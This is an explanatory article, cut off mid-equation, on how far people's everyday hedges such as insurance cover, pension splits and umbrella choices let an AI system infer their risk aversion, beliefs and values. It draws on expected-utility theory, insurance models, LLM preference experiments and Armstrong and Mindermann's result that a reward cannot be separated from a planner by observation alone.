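# How much hedged everyday decisions reveal about people's values to AI systems

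## What a hedged decision is and what an observer may learn from it

A hedged decision is a choice that gives up something in one possible outcome to be better off in another. People hedge constantly, for example by insuring a car, carrying an umbrella under a grey sky, keeping part of a pension in bonds, or paying extra for a ticket they can cancel. Anyone who hedges has weighed the protection against what they give up for it. An observer, meaning any person, firm or AI system that draws conclusions from someone's choices, may therefore hope to infer from the hedge what the person values, including how cautious they are about money, how much they would pay for health, and perhaps even how they vote. Economists have attempted this kind of inference since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed studying preferences through purchases. Software that holds records of people's shopping, journeys and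 conversations now does much of the observing.

### Hedges, gambles and cautious words

A hedge, like a lottery ticket, makes one outcome worse and another better. But a hedge improves the outcome that would otherwise be bad, so it narrows the gap between good and bad luck, whereas a lottery ticket widens it. A sure choice, such as tea over coffee when both are on the counter, is not a hedge because it involves no luck. Hedged speech is different too, because someone who writes "it might possibly be worth seeing a doctor" has committed to very little but has not given anything up for protection. Chat logs contain a great deal of hedged speech, most of which is evidence of uncertainty or good manners. An AI system can seldom learn from it about a person's value tradeoffs, meaning how much of one good they will give up for another.

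Six everyday hedges, with the most obvious tradeoff in each:

| Decision | Cost if nothing goes wrong | Protection if something does | Value tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low insurance deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays) | A higher premium | A smaller bill after an accident | Certain money now against a larger loss later |
| Pension split between shares and bonds | Less growth if shares do well | A smaller fall if shares crash | Average retirement income against security |
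| Refundable fare | A dearer ticket | Money back if plans change | Money against flexibility |
| Early departure for the airport | An idle hour at the gate | Catching the flight despite a traffic jam | Time against the risk of missing the flight |
| Vaccination | A sore arm, some time, a small risk of side effects | Milder illness, or none, after exposure | Minor discomfort now against later health |
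| Second medical opinion | A fee and a delay, if the first doctor was right | A chance to avoid the wrong treatment | Money and time against health |

The deductible, the pension split and the departure time can each be a partial hedge, whose size the person chooses between none and full. That size carries more information than a plain yes or no. The last column also simplifies real decisions. For example, a vaccination protects other people too, and someone may accept or refuse it out of trust in doctors or loyalty to a political camp.

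### From the choice back to the tradeoff

To get from a hedge to a tradeoff, an observer needs some theory of how people choose. The usual starting point is expected utility. A person who follows it takes each thing that could happen, multiplies how much they value it by how likely it is, adds up the results for each available act, and picks the act with the highest total:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

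Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the person does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome, a number measuring how strongly the person prefers it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard illustration, in which a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three values were 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella at home would have an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker would leave it.

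The two walkers agree about the weather and about which outcome is best and which is worst. They choose differently only because they differ in how strongly they prefer some outcomes to others. A choice under uncertainty therefore reveals something about the strength of a person's preferences, which a choice between tea and coffee does not. If "wet" is worth 0 and "dry with free hands" is worth 1, anyone who takes the umbrella at a 60% chance of rain must value "dry but encumbered" above 0.4, and anyone who leaves it must value that outcome below 0.4. The observer learns only this one inequality, and only if they know what chance of rain the walker had in mind.

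Risk aversion, often written γ (gamma), is how strongly a person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Zero means indifference to risk. Offered $50 for certain or a coin toss for $100, many people take the $50. In expected utility theory, they do this because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. If utility grows as the square root of money (γ = 0.5 on the most common scale), the coin toss has an expected utility of half of √100, which is 5. A sure $25 has the same utility, so this person would prefer any sure amount above $25 to the coin toss.

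In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli described a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper could not. If someone turns the ticket down, an observer who doesn't know how much money they have may mistake poverty for a cautious temperament.

A revealed preference is one inferred from what someone chooses rather than from what they say. Under the simplest rule, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a person who picks X when Y was also available is taken to consider X at least as good as Y. The entry's counterexample is Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple out of politeness but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who applied the rule mechanically would conclude that she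 prefers having no apple in the first case and having one in the second, although only what good manners required had changed.

Economists and philosophers also disagree about what a revealed preference is. Behaviourists treat it as a compact description of a pattern of choices. Mentalists such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman treat preferences as states of mind, and argue that most serious choices also depend on beliefs. A student, for example, picks a degree partly because of what they expect it to lead to. This disagreement hardly matters to an advertiser who only wants to know what sells, but it matters for interpreting hedges because every hedge involves a belief about what might go wrong.

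### Predicting a trait, recovering a preference

Suppose a shopper spends $60 on a home blood-pressure monitor. The purchase is a modest hedge, because the money is well spent if the monitor catches a problem early and wasted if the readings are always normal. The shop's software predicts from the purchase that the shopper is over 55 and has high blood pressure. Even if both predictions are right, they don't show how much money the shopper would give up for better health. Perhaps a doctor insisted on the monitor, or an insurer will refund it. The shopper might have paid $600, or might have refused to pay $65. Even if they spent their own money on a monitor for their own use, the sale shows only that they preferred it to $60, given what they believed about their heart.

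The guess about age and illness is trait prediction, which means guessing a label from correlations without modelling why the person chose. Working out the exchange rate between money and health would be preference recovery, which means estimating the tradeoff that produced a choice in order to predict new choices. An observer could succeed at either one without the other. For example, an observer could know to the dollar what someone will pay to lower their risk of a stroke without knowing their age.

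Researchers have long had separate methods for summarising behaviour and for inferring the preferences and beliefs behind it, a distinction Rawat and Rust (2026) draw in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In machine learning, imitation learning copies what people do in each situation, while inverse reinforcement learning works back from behaviour to the goals that would explain it.

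The extra effort is worthwhile when circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so past data contain almost no examples of what buyers do when the tax is low. Rawat and Rust report that economists estimated what Danish drivers want from a car, then used those preferences to simulate tax rates that Denmark had never tried. A model that had learned only which Danes buy which cars could not have done this.

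In an example from daily life, researchers at Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against one another, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Some of those tradeoffs probably involve hedging, since a driver may accept a longer road to avoid a possible jam. But the system was built to recommend good routes to everybody, so its success isn't evidence that one driver's trips reveal that driver's values.

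Recovering people's values also requires accounting for choices that look random from outside. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see some of what makes it best, such as a sore knee or a promise to a friend. Two people in what looks like the same situation can therefore choose differently, and the observer can at most estimate how probable each choice is.

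### How to score a guess

People usually describe what AI can infer with a single number. Accuracy is the most familiar such number and the easiest to misread. Suppose 100 of 1,000 shoppers have diabetes. Program A labels everybody "no diabetes". Program B flags 150 shoppers as having diabetes, and 70 of them do.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers with diabetes found | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
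| Healthy shoppers wrongly flagged | 0 of 900 | 80 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Program A classifies 90% of the shoppers correctly but has learned nothing from anyone's shopping. Program B makes slightly more mistakes overall, but nearly half of the people it flags have diabetes, compared with one in ten of all shoppers. Accuracy therefore has to be compared with a baseline, which is the score a guesser would get with no information about the individual, here 90%.

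AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. Google's guide for developers explains it as the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Here, it is the probability that the program gives a random shopper with diabetes a higher score than a random shopper without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

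A program with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 shoppers had diabetes and Program B kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, its AUC would still be 0.81, but it would find 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 88 people without diabetes.

For quantities such as income, researchers mostly report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the guesses and the true values have no straight-line relation. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Facebook Likes and status updates, without singling out hedges, and reached a correlation of up to 0.43. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in income that the guesses account for, which is about 18% here. The typical error is only about 10% smaller than if the researchers had guessed the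 average income for everyone. That may be plenty for an advertiser choosing among millions of people, but it is very little help in judging one person.

None of these scores measures preference recovery, and a recent experiment shows how much the two can differ. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave Americans pairs of short life stories that differed in income, length of life, hardship at work and other ways, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers also gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The stories stated no odds, so the choices were tradeoffs but not hedges.

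Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. Because choices were split about evenly, the correlation between their choices is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, or 0.22. GPT-5.4's answers had a higher correlation with a person's choice, 0.33 when the model answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model's answer was therefore a better guide to what a person would pick than another person's choice was.

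The researchers then calculated the monetary values implied by the choices, such as how much income a longer life was worth. The reasoned answers had predicted choices better than the quick ones, but the values they implied were further from the human ones. For length of life and hardship at work, the two attributes whose values could be estimated well from the human data, the quick answers came within 50% of the human values, while the reasoned answers were off by 50% to 150%.

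Both versions estimated the average preferences of Americans. Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status, number of children, and answers to eight questions about attitudes to risk, money and similar topics, but this did not meaningfully improve the results.

People's inconsistency limits how well an observer can predict their choices. Respondents who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random in about 30% of cases. If so, an observer who knew everyone's true preferences would still predict only about 85% of their choices correctly.

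### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody appears to have given an AI system a broad sample of people's everyday hedges and checked the values it infers, so the evidence has to come from related research. Theory can show whether unlimited data would be enough to single out one explanation, which is the question of identification. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the odds and prices and can test an inferred preference against the same person's next choices, though usually for small stakes. Insurance, pension and vaccination records involve real money and real illness, but researchers have to estimate what people believed about their risks.

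Studies of purchases, adverts and chat logs cover far more of ordinary life, but they mostly test trait prediction. Digital twins are language models that are given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Work on them can show whether knowing the individual adds anything to knowing people in general. Testing whether any of this knowledge gives someone power over others requires experiments on personalisation, which means changing a message, offer or price according to what the sender knows or infers about the recipient. Research on obfuscation, where people make choices or add noise so that an observer learns less, can show what people give up to keep their preferences private.

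## Theory: why a partial hedge reveals more than an all-or-nothing choice

Insurance is the simplest case for working out what a hedge reveals, because the loss, the price and the amount of protection are all sums of money. A choice between full cover and none, like the walker's decision about the umbrella, shows the observer only whether the person's risk aversion is above or below some threshold. A customer who can buy any amount and chooses 60% has also turned down 59% and 61%. If they chose carefully, the observer can write an equation and solve it for their risk aversion.

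### The best amount of cover

Princeton University's *Demand for Insurance* (2009), a set of lecture notes, uses a model with two outcomes, in which the customer either suffers one loss of a known size or doesn't. Let $W$ be the customer's wealth, $L$ the possible loss, $p$ the chance of that loss, $q$ the price of each dollar of cover and $C$ the number of dollars of cover they buy. They pay $qC$ whatever happens and receive $C$ after a loss, so they end up with one of two amounts:

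$$W_{\text{no loss}} = W - qC \qquad\qquad W_{\text{loss}} = W - L + (1-q)C$$

Their expected utility is $(1-p)\,u(W_{\text{no loss}}) + p\,u(W_{\text{loss}})$, where $u$ is the utility of wealth. The slope of $u$, written $u'$, is marginal utility, which is how much one more dollar is worth to them at a given level of wealth.

Now consider one extra dollar of cover. With probability $1-p$ nothing goes wrong, and the customer is $q$ dollars poorer for having bought it. With probability $p$ the loss happens, and they are $1-q$ dollars richer. If they already hold the best amount of cover, the expected harm and the expected benefit of that extra dollar are equal, so $(1-p)\,q\,u'(W_{\text{no loss}}) = p\,(1-q)\,u'(W_{\text{loss}})$. Rearranging gives the condition for the best partial hedge:

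$$\frac{u'(W_{\text{loss}})}{u'(W_{\text{no loss}})} = \frac{(1-p)\,q}{p\,(1-q)}$$

The right-hand side contains only the odds and the price. The left-hand side describes the customer's preferences at two levels of wealth, and the observer can calculate both levels from the amount of cover.

If the price is fair ($q = p$), the right-hand side is 1. A dollar must then be worth the same with or without the loss, which for a risk-averse person means having the same wealth either way. Everyone who dislikes risk therefore buys full cover, so the observer can't tell slight dislike from intense dislike. If the insurer adds a proportional markup, the best choice is less than full cover. Economists call these two results Mossin's theorem, which *Mossin's Theorem for Upper-Limit Insurance Policies* (Schlesinger, 2006) extended to policies that cap the payout. The markup, which insurers nearly always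 charge, makes the size of a hedge informative.

### A customer who insures 60% of a loss

Suppose a customer has $20,000 and faces a 5% chance of losing $10,000. Cover costs 6 cents per dollar. They insure 60% of the loss, paying $360 for $6,000 of cover. They will have $19,640 if nothing happens and $15,640 if the loss occurs. The right-hand side of the condition is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.06}{0.05 \times 0.94} \approx 1.213$$

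A dollar after the loss is therefore worth about 1.21 times as much to this customer as a dollar when there is no loss. The observer can infer this ratio without assuming a particular formula for utility.

A formula is necessary to turn that ratio into a value of γ. The most common one makes the marginal value of a dollar equal to $c^{-\gamma}$, where $c$ is the person's wealth. The condition becomes

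$$\left(\frac{19{,}640}{15{,}640}\right)^{\gamma} \approx 1.213, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma \approx \frac{\ln 1.213}{\ln 1.256} \approx 0.85$$

Now suppose the insurer sells only full cover, for $600. A customer who buys it has $19,400 for certain. One who refuses has a 95% chance of keeping $20,000 and a 5% chance of being left with $10,000. The two options have equal expected utility when γ is about 0.6, so buying reveals only that a customer's γ is above that. It might be 0.85 or 5. Refusing reveals only that it is below that, which groups people who don't mind risk at all with people whose γ is 0.5. Someone with a γ of 0.5 would have insured 37% of the loss if they could have chosen how much to cover.

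Even when customers can buy any amount of cover, a choice at the end of the range gives only a bound on γ. If someone can buy any amount at 6 cents and buys nothing, even the first dollar of cover isn't worth its price to them. Their γ is at most about 0.28, and could be zero.

Roboticists have found the same pattern in a setting without hedging. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that shows a user two ways of doing a task, such as carrying a drink over a stove or around it. From the user's comparison, the robot estimates how much weight they give to features such as distance and safety. A plain choice carries at most one bit of information and rules out every set of weights on one side of a dividing line. If the user instead moves a slider to show how strongly they prefer one path, only the weights lying exactly on a line remain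 possible. A slider pushed all the way to one end again gives only an inequality, as does a customer's decision to buy no cover.

Wilde and colleagues proved that, for the same questions and a user who makes no errors, the robot's worst possible mistake is never larger with the slider than with plain choices. Two user studies suggested that sliders also help with real users, who make errors. But a slider has no natural unit, so the robot must also estimate how far each user moves it for a given strength of preference. In insurance, the price supplies the unit, because every extra dollar of cover costs 6 cents.

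### Choosing from a short menu

Most insurers offer a few deductibles rather than a free choice of cover. Suppose the customer must choose one of these three policies, each priced at 6 cents per dollar of cover:

| Deductible | Cover | Premium | Customers who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 30% | $180 | γ below about 0.59 |
| $4,000 | 60% | $360 | γ between about 0.59 and 1.38 |
| $1,000 | 90% | $540 | γ above about 1.38 |

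A customer who takes the $4,000 deductible gets the same contract, at the same premium, as the one who freely chose 60% cover. But the observer can no longer conclude that this customer's γ is 0.85, only that it lies in an interval, because people who would have liked 50% or 70% cover also pick the middle policy. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) explains that a menu of three deductibles generally divides the scale of risk aversion into three ranges. More closely spaced deductibles would narrow these ranges, while a coarser menu gives the customer some privacy.

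The observer also has to know which policies the customer considered. A customer who never noticed the $1,000 deductible and picked $4,000 over $7,000 has revealed only that their γ is above 0.59. Molinari, Coughlin and Teitelbaum (2021) found that low levels of risk aversion can explain real choices of car-insurance deductibles if households consider different sets of options.

### Repeated choices at different prices

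One partial hedge is enough to estimate γ if the observer has the right formula for utility, but it can't show whether the formula is right. A popular alternative is constant absolute risk aversion, under which someone's attitude to a gamble over a fixed sum doesn't change as they get richer. It fits the choice of 60% cover at 6 cents just as well. The two formulas differ in what they predict when the price changes:

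| Price per dollar of cover | Cover if marginal value is $c^{-\gamma}$ | Cover if absolute risk aversion is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 cents | 78% | 79% |
| 6 cents | 60% | 60% |
| 7 cents | 32% | 26% |
| 8 cents | 11% | None |

The observer learns most from prices at which the remaining explanations predict different choices. A second choice at 8 cents would clearly separate the two formulas, while one at 5.5 cents would hardly help.

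Repeated choices can also show that no single γ fits a person's behavior. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) gave 93 people at Berkeley 50 chances each to divide tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, at prices that changed every round. One participant put everything into the cheaper account when the prices were far apart, as someone indifferent to risk would, but divided the tokens almost equally when the prices were close, as an extremely cautious person would. A γ estimated from only one of those rounds would have failed to predict this person's choices in other rounds.

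All-or-nothing choices also become more informative with repetition, but more slowly. A customer who buys full cover at $600 and refuses it at $700 has a γ between about 0.6 and 1.1, and offers at prices in between would narrow the range. An insurer could instead offer different prices to many similar households. Barseghyan and colleagues show that the share who buy at each price is enough to determine the distribution of their risk aversion, if they all face the same known risk and follow expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion. The insurer would then know how many customers are very cautious, but would still have only an upper or lower bound on each customer's risk aversion.

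But asking more questions can itself change the answers. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, offered online workers either $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. When asked this question on its own, 23% took the gamble, compared with 45% when it was one line in a list with varying odds. An observer who treated every line of the list as a separate decision would conclude that these workers were more willing to gamble than their single choices suggest.

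Savers repeatedly make partial hedges, without a questionnaire, as they decide how much risk to hold in their investments. Dybvig and Rogers (1997) proved in *Recovery of Preferences from Observed Wealth in a Single Realization* that an observer can infer an investor's preferences from a single path of the investor's wealth. The proof assumes that investors can trade every relevant risk and that the observer knows the odds of each return. Their numerical results suggest that even five years of noisy monthly records would contain useful information.

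Any real record of choices is finite, though, so it leaves gaps between them. *Recovering utility* (2023) points out that even when a theory allows only one utility function to represent someone's preferences, it may not guarantee that an observer can get close to that function from a limited number of choices. The paper proves that guarantee under added conditions, chiefly a form of the assumption that people prefer more money to less.

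### When people choose imperfectly

The equation for γ assumes that 60% is exactly the customer's best choice, but the customer has little reason to be so exact. For someone whose γ is 0.85, 60% cover is worth as much as $19,421 for certain. Full cover gives them $19,400, only $21 less. With 40% or 80% cover, they are less than $7 worse off than with 60%. If they ignore differences of less than $7, they may choose anything from 40% to 80%, and the equation would then give a γ anywhere from 0.53 to 1.8.

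Observers therefore need a model of error as well as a model of preference. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people facing the same risky choice again are consistent about 75–85% of the time. They attribute the errors to causes such as limited attention, changes in mood and misunderstanding the question. The usual way to represent such errors is the logit model, which gives each option $a$ a probability that rises with its value:

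$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V_a/\sigma}}{\sum_b e^{V_b/\sigma}}$$

Here $V_a$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, the sum runs over all the options $b$, and σ (sigma) is the typical size of the errors. The person almost always picks the best option when σ is close to zero, and chooses almost at random when it is very large. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula softmax, and Rawat and Rust show how the two fields arrived at it separately.

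Under this model no choice completely rules out any γ, but each choice makes some values more plausible than others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$P(\gamma \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{P(\text{choice} \mid \gamma)\,P(\gamma)}{\sum_{g} P(\text{choice} \mid g)\,P(g)}$$

The observer starts with a probability $P(\gamma)$ for each candidate value, multiplies it by how likely someone with that $\gamma$ would be to make the choice, and divides by the sum of these products over every candidate $g$ so that the results add up to 1. After the next choice, the observer repeats the calculation with the updated probabilities, as *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) describes for survey answers.

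Suppose the observer considers three values of γ equally likely, and that errors have a σ of $50. The customer buys full cover when it costs $600, and later refuses it at $750:

| γ | Most they would pay for full cover | At the start | After buying at $600 | After also refusing at $750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $547 | 33% | 13% | 28% |
| 0.85 | $649 | 33% | 37% | 70% |
| 2 | $952 | 33% | 50% | 2% |

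Someone with a γ of 0.3 would buy cover at $600 only by mistake, 26% of the time. Someone with a γ of 0.85 would buy it 73% of the time, and someone with a γ of 2 over 99% of the time, so the purchase shifts probability towards the most cautious candidate. Refusing cover at $750 then nearly rules that candidate out, because they would refuse it less than 2% of the time. The observer can treat a choice of 60% cover in the same way, by calculating how likely each candidate would be to choose that amount. This gives a spread of plausible values for γ instead of exactly 0.85.

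In practice the observer doesn't know σ either. A customer who sometimes buys at $600 and sometimes refuses may be careless or close to indifferent at that price. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies choices made by AI models, estimates preferences and errors together, so uncertainty about one carries over into the estimate of the other.

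Barseghyan and colleagues warn that the logit model can make very cautious people appear to choose at random. This can happen if $V$ is expected utility and σ is the same for everyone, because a higher γ can greatly shrink the differences in utility. Measuring $V$ in dollars, as in the table, avoids this problem when the choice is between a sure amount and a gamble.

An observer who can choose the questions learns much faster. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that starts with a finite list of possible attitudes to risk, asks people to choose between two investments, and selects each question based on the previous answers. They prove that its error shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of questions, even though people sometimes answer wrongly. The program can only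 find the best match on its list. Someone who only watches another person's everyday hedges is limited to the prices that person happens to meet, but an insurer or a shop can vary its own prices.

### Four assumptions behind the estimate

The figure of 0.85 assumes, first, that the customer and the observer both put the chance of loss at 5%. A customer who thought the chance was higher would want more cover, even with the same attitude to risk. However, *The identification of fundamentals* (Polemarchakis, 2023) gives conditions under which enough variation in prices and wealth would reveal both beliefs and attitudes to risk.

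The observer must also know the customer's wealth, as with Bernoulli's lottery ticket. If the customer has $40,000 instead of $20,000, the same purchase implies a γ of 1.8. Researchers who don't know a person's wealth often assume a plausible figure or use the value of the person's home. They wouldn't need to know it if people had constant absolute risk aversion, but most economists doubt that this describes people accurately.

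The third assumption is that the customer freely chooses the amount. It fails if there are only a few options, if a lender requires a certain level of cover, or if the customer accepts whatever the website has already ticked.

Finally, the observer needs a correct model of how the customer chooses. Chen and Liu show that this model doesn't always need a specific formula for utility. Their method assumes only that each extra dollar is worth something, but no more than the one before, and that its value has an upper limit. But the method still relies on expected utility theory, which fits small everyday hedges badly.

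Suppose the customer with $20,000 also insures 60% of a possible $200 loss, such as a broken phone, at the same odds and price. The equation now gives a γ of about 48. Someone with that γ would pay over $9,300 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $10,000, which hardly anyone would do. The economist Matthew Rabin made the general argument in 2000 that, under expected utility, noticeable caution about small sums implies absurd caution about larger ones. One possible reply, described by Barseghyan and colleagues, is that people may not apply the same utility function to every decision. If so, an observer can't assume that a γ worked out from someone's phone insurance also applies to their pension.

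## Theory: what choices alone cannot reveal

The customer who insured 60% of a possible $10,000 loss has a γ of 0.85 only if they believe the chance of loss is 5%. An observer sees the purchase but not the belief. If the price, the customer's wealth and the amount of cover stay the same and only the belief changes, the implied γ changes a great deal:

| Chance of loss the customer has in mind | γ implied by 60% cover at 6 cents |
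|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1 |
| 3% | 3.2 |
| 4% | 1.87 |
| 5% | 0.85 |
| 5.5% | 0.41 |

A cautious optimist who puts the chance at 4% and a bolder pessimist who puts it at 5.5% therefore buy the same policy. This small difference in belief matters because γ depends on how overpriced the cover looks. At 6 cents per dollar of cover, the optimist pays 50% more than they expect to get back on average. The pessimist pays only 9% more, so a much weaker dislike of risk is enough for them to buy it.

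If the customer is risk-averse, the purchase rules out a belief that the chance is 6% or more, because someone with that belief would think the cover fair or cheap and insure the whole loss. Any belief below 6% is consistent with the purchase for some value of γ. Someone who knows the true odds but acts as if small chances were larger than they are can also be mistaken for a pessimist. Economists have tried to measure this habit in insurance records.

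### When an outcome changes what money is worth

The calculation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to someone with $15,640 whether or not they have suffered a loss. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of money to a person depends on what has happened as well as on how much they have.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win an election but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no winnings could matter to her afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him, so anyone who infers her forecast from her bets will get it wrong.

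The problem is a general one. The standard argument that choices reveal beliefs comes from Leonard Savage, who in 1954 listed conditions under which a person chooses as if they had one set of probabilities and one utility function. The probabilities in this theory appear to be unique. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the short piece of algebra that shows otherwise. Let $p_s$ be the probability that a person gives to outcome $s$, let $x_s$ be what they would have in that outcome, and let $r_s$ be any other set of positive probabilities that add up to 1. Then

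$$\sum_s p_s\,u(x_s)=\sum_s r_s\left[\frac{p_s}{r_s}\,u(x_s)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the expected utility of someone with beliefs $p$ who values money the same in every outcome. The right-hand side is the expected utility of someone with beliefs $r$, whose utility in each outcome is multiplied by $p_s/r_s$. Because the $r_s$ cancel, every option has the same expected utility for both people, so they make the same choices at any price.

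In the insurance example, nobody could tell from choices alone whether a customer thinks the chance of a loss is 5%, or thinks it is 4% but values money about 26% more after a loss. Money might matter more then because the loss would come with an injury, and the customer could use the money to pay for help at home.

Baccelli takes an illustration from a 1990 paper by Schervish and colleagues, retold here with dollars and euros. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning $100 if a law passes and winning $100 if it fails. An observer would conclude that they consider the two outcomes equally likely. But suppose a dollar will buy one euro if the law passes and half a euro if it fails. The same person is then indifferent between €100 if it passes and €50 if it fails, so an observer who records bets in euros would conclude that they think failure is twice as likely.

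Some forms of state-dependent utility do show up in choices. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, describe a life insurance buyer who is indifferent to risk while alive but cautious about the money left behind at death. With $100 at stake, this person would rather bet on a 5% chance that pays out during life than on a 33% chance that pays out after death. With $25 at stake, they prefer the second bet. Savage's conditions rule out this reversal, so an observer who saw it would know the simple model was wrong.

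*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) gives another example, in which a Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In one of Baccelli's variations, if she died, Mr Smith would give up all worldly concerns and prefer to have less money. His bets would then suggest that he considers her death less likely than an impossible event, which would also alert the observer.

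A simple rescaling of utility leaves no such trace. Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, describes the assumption that utility is the same in every outcome as a convention that has no consequences for choice. Watching how people respond to news doesn't help either. Karni and Schmeidler point out that two rival descriptions that fit a person's choices still imply the same choices after both are updated by Bayes' rule on the same event.

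### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

So far the customer has chosen sensibly, given their beliefs and needs. But people also forget, procrastinate and misjudge, and their values are harder to infer when the observer doesn't know how they err. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that the observer already knows a person's entire policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation, so watching them further would add nothing. The observer tries to split this policy into a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each thing, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes.

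Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply produce the observed policy whatever the reward is. Suppose a customer buys 60% cover at 6 cents, 32% at 7 cents and so on. Each of these explanations fits every purchase:

| What the customer wants | How the customer plans |
|---|---|
| Security at a reasonable price | Sensibly |
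| Nothing at all | By following a fixed script |
| To make exactly these purchases | By taking whatever is most rewarding at once |
| To avoid exactly these purchases | By taking whatever is least rewarding at once |
| The opposite of security at a reasonable price | By reliably working against their own goal |

More data cannot distinguish between them, because each predicts everything the customer will ever do. An AI system trying to serve this customer would have little to guide it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, however the system acts, its shortfall on some possible goal is at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

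Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they argue in three steps that this rule fails here:

1. Anyone who has a goal and a planner can work out the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
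2. The fixed script needs only the policy and a few extra lines, as do the explanations in which the purchases are themselves what the customer wants or wants to avoid. These explanations are therefore about as short as any can be.
3. A realistic explanation must also state how large each bias is. For example, people's willingness to pay for goods can shift with an irrelevant number they have just seen, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The purchases alone don't settle such details, so a realistic explanation is probably longer than the empty ones.

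The rule cannot even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Only two minus signs separate "wants security and plans well" from "wants the opposite and chooses the actions that serve that goal worst", so the two explanations are nearly the same length.

The third step is a conjecture that the shortest way to predict everything a person does is to describe what they want and how they go wrong. The evidence for it includes people's disagreements about what counts as rational. If the conjecture is true, the realistic explanation would be about as short as the empty ones, so simplicity would no longer count against it but wouldn't single it out either. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is a single character.

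Yet people judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions cannot come from observation alone.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help show what they value. In one example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, its code could show whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But a reader of the code would still have to know what its variables stood for, and it is much harder to work out what represents what in a human brain.

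### Ambiguity in people who plan well

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually avoid the worst of this by assuming that people choose well, apart from random errors. Even then, more than one goal can fit, as Rawat and Rust show in their survey. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and β (beta) the weight the person puts on the next period compared with this one. Now give every situation $s$ any number $F(s)$, and let $\bar F(s,a)$ be the average of these numbers over the situations that may come next, weighted by how likely each one is. The following reward then produces exactly the same behaviour:

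$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-F(s)+\beta\,\bar F(s,a)$$

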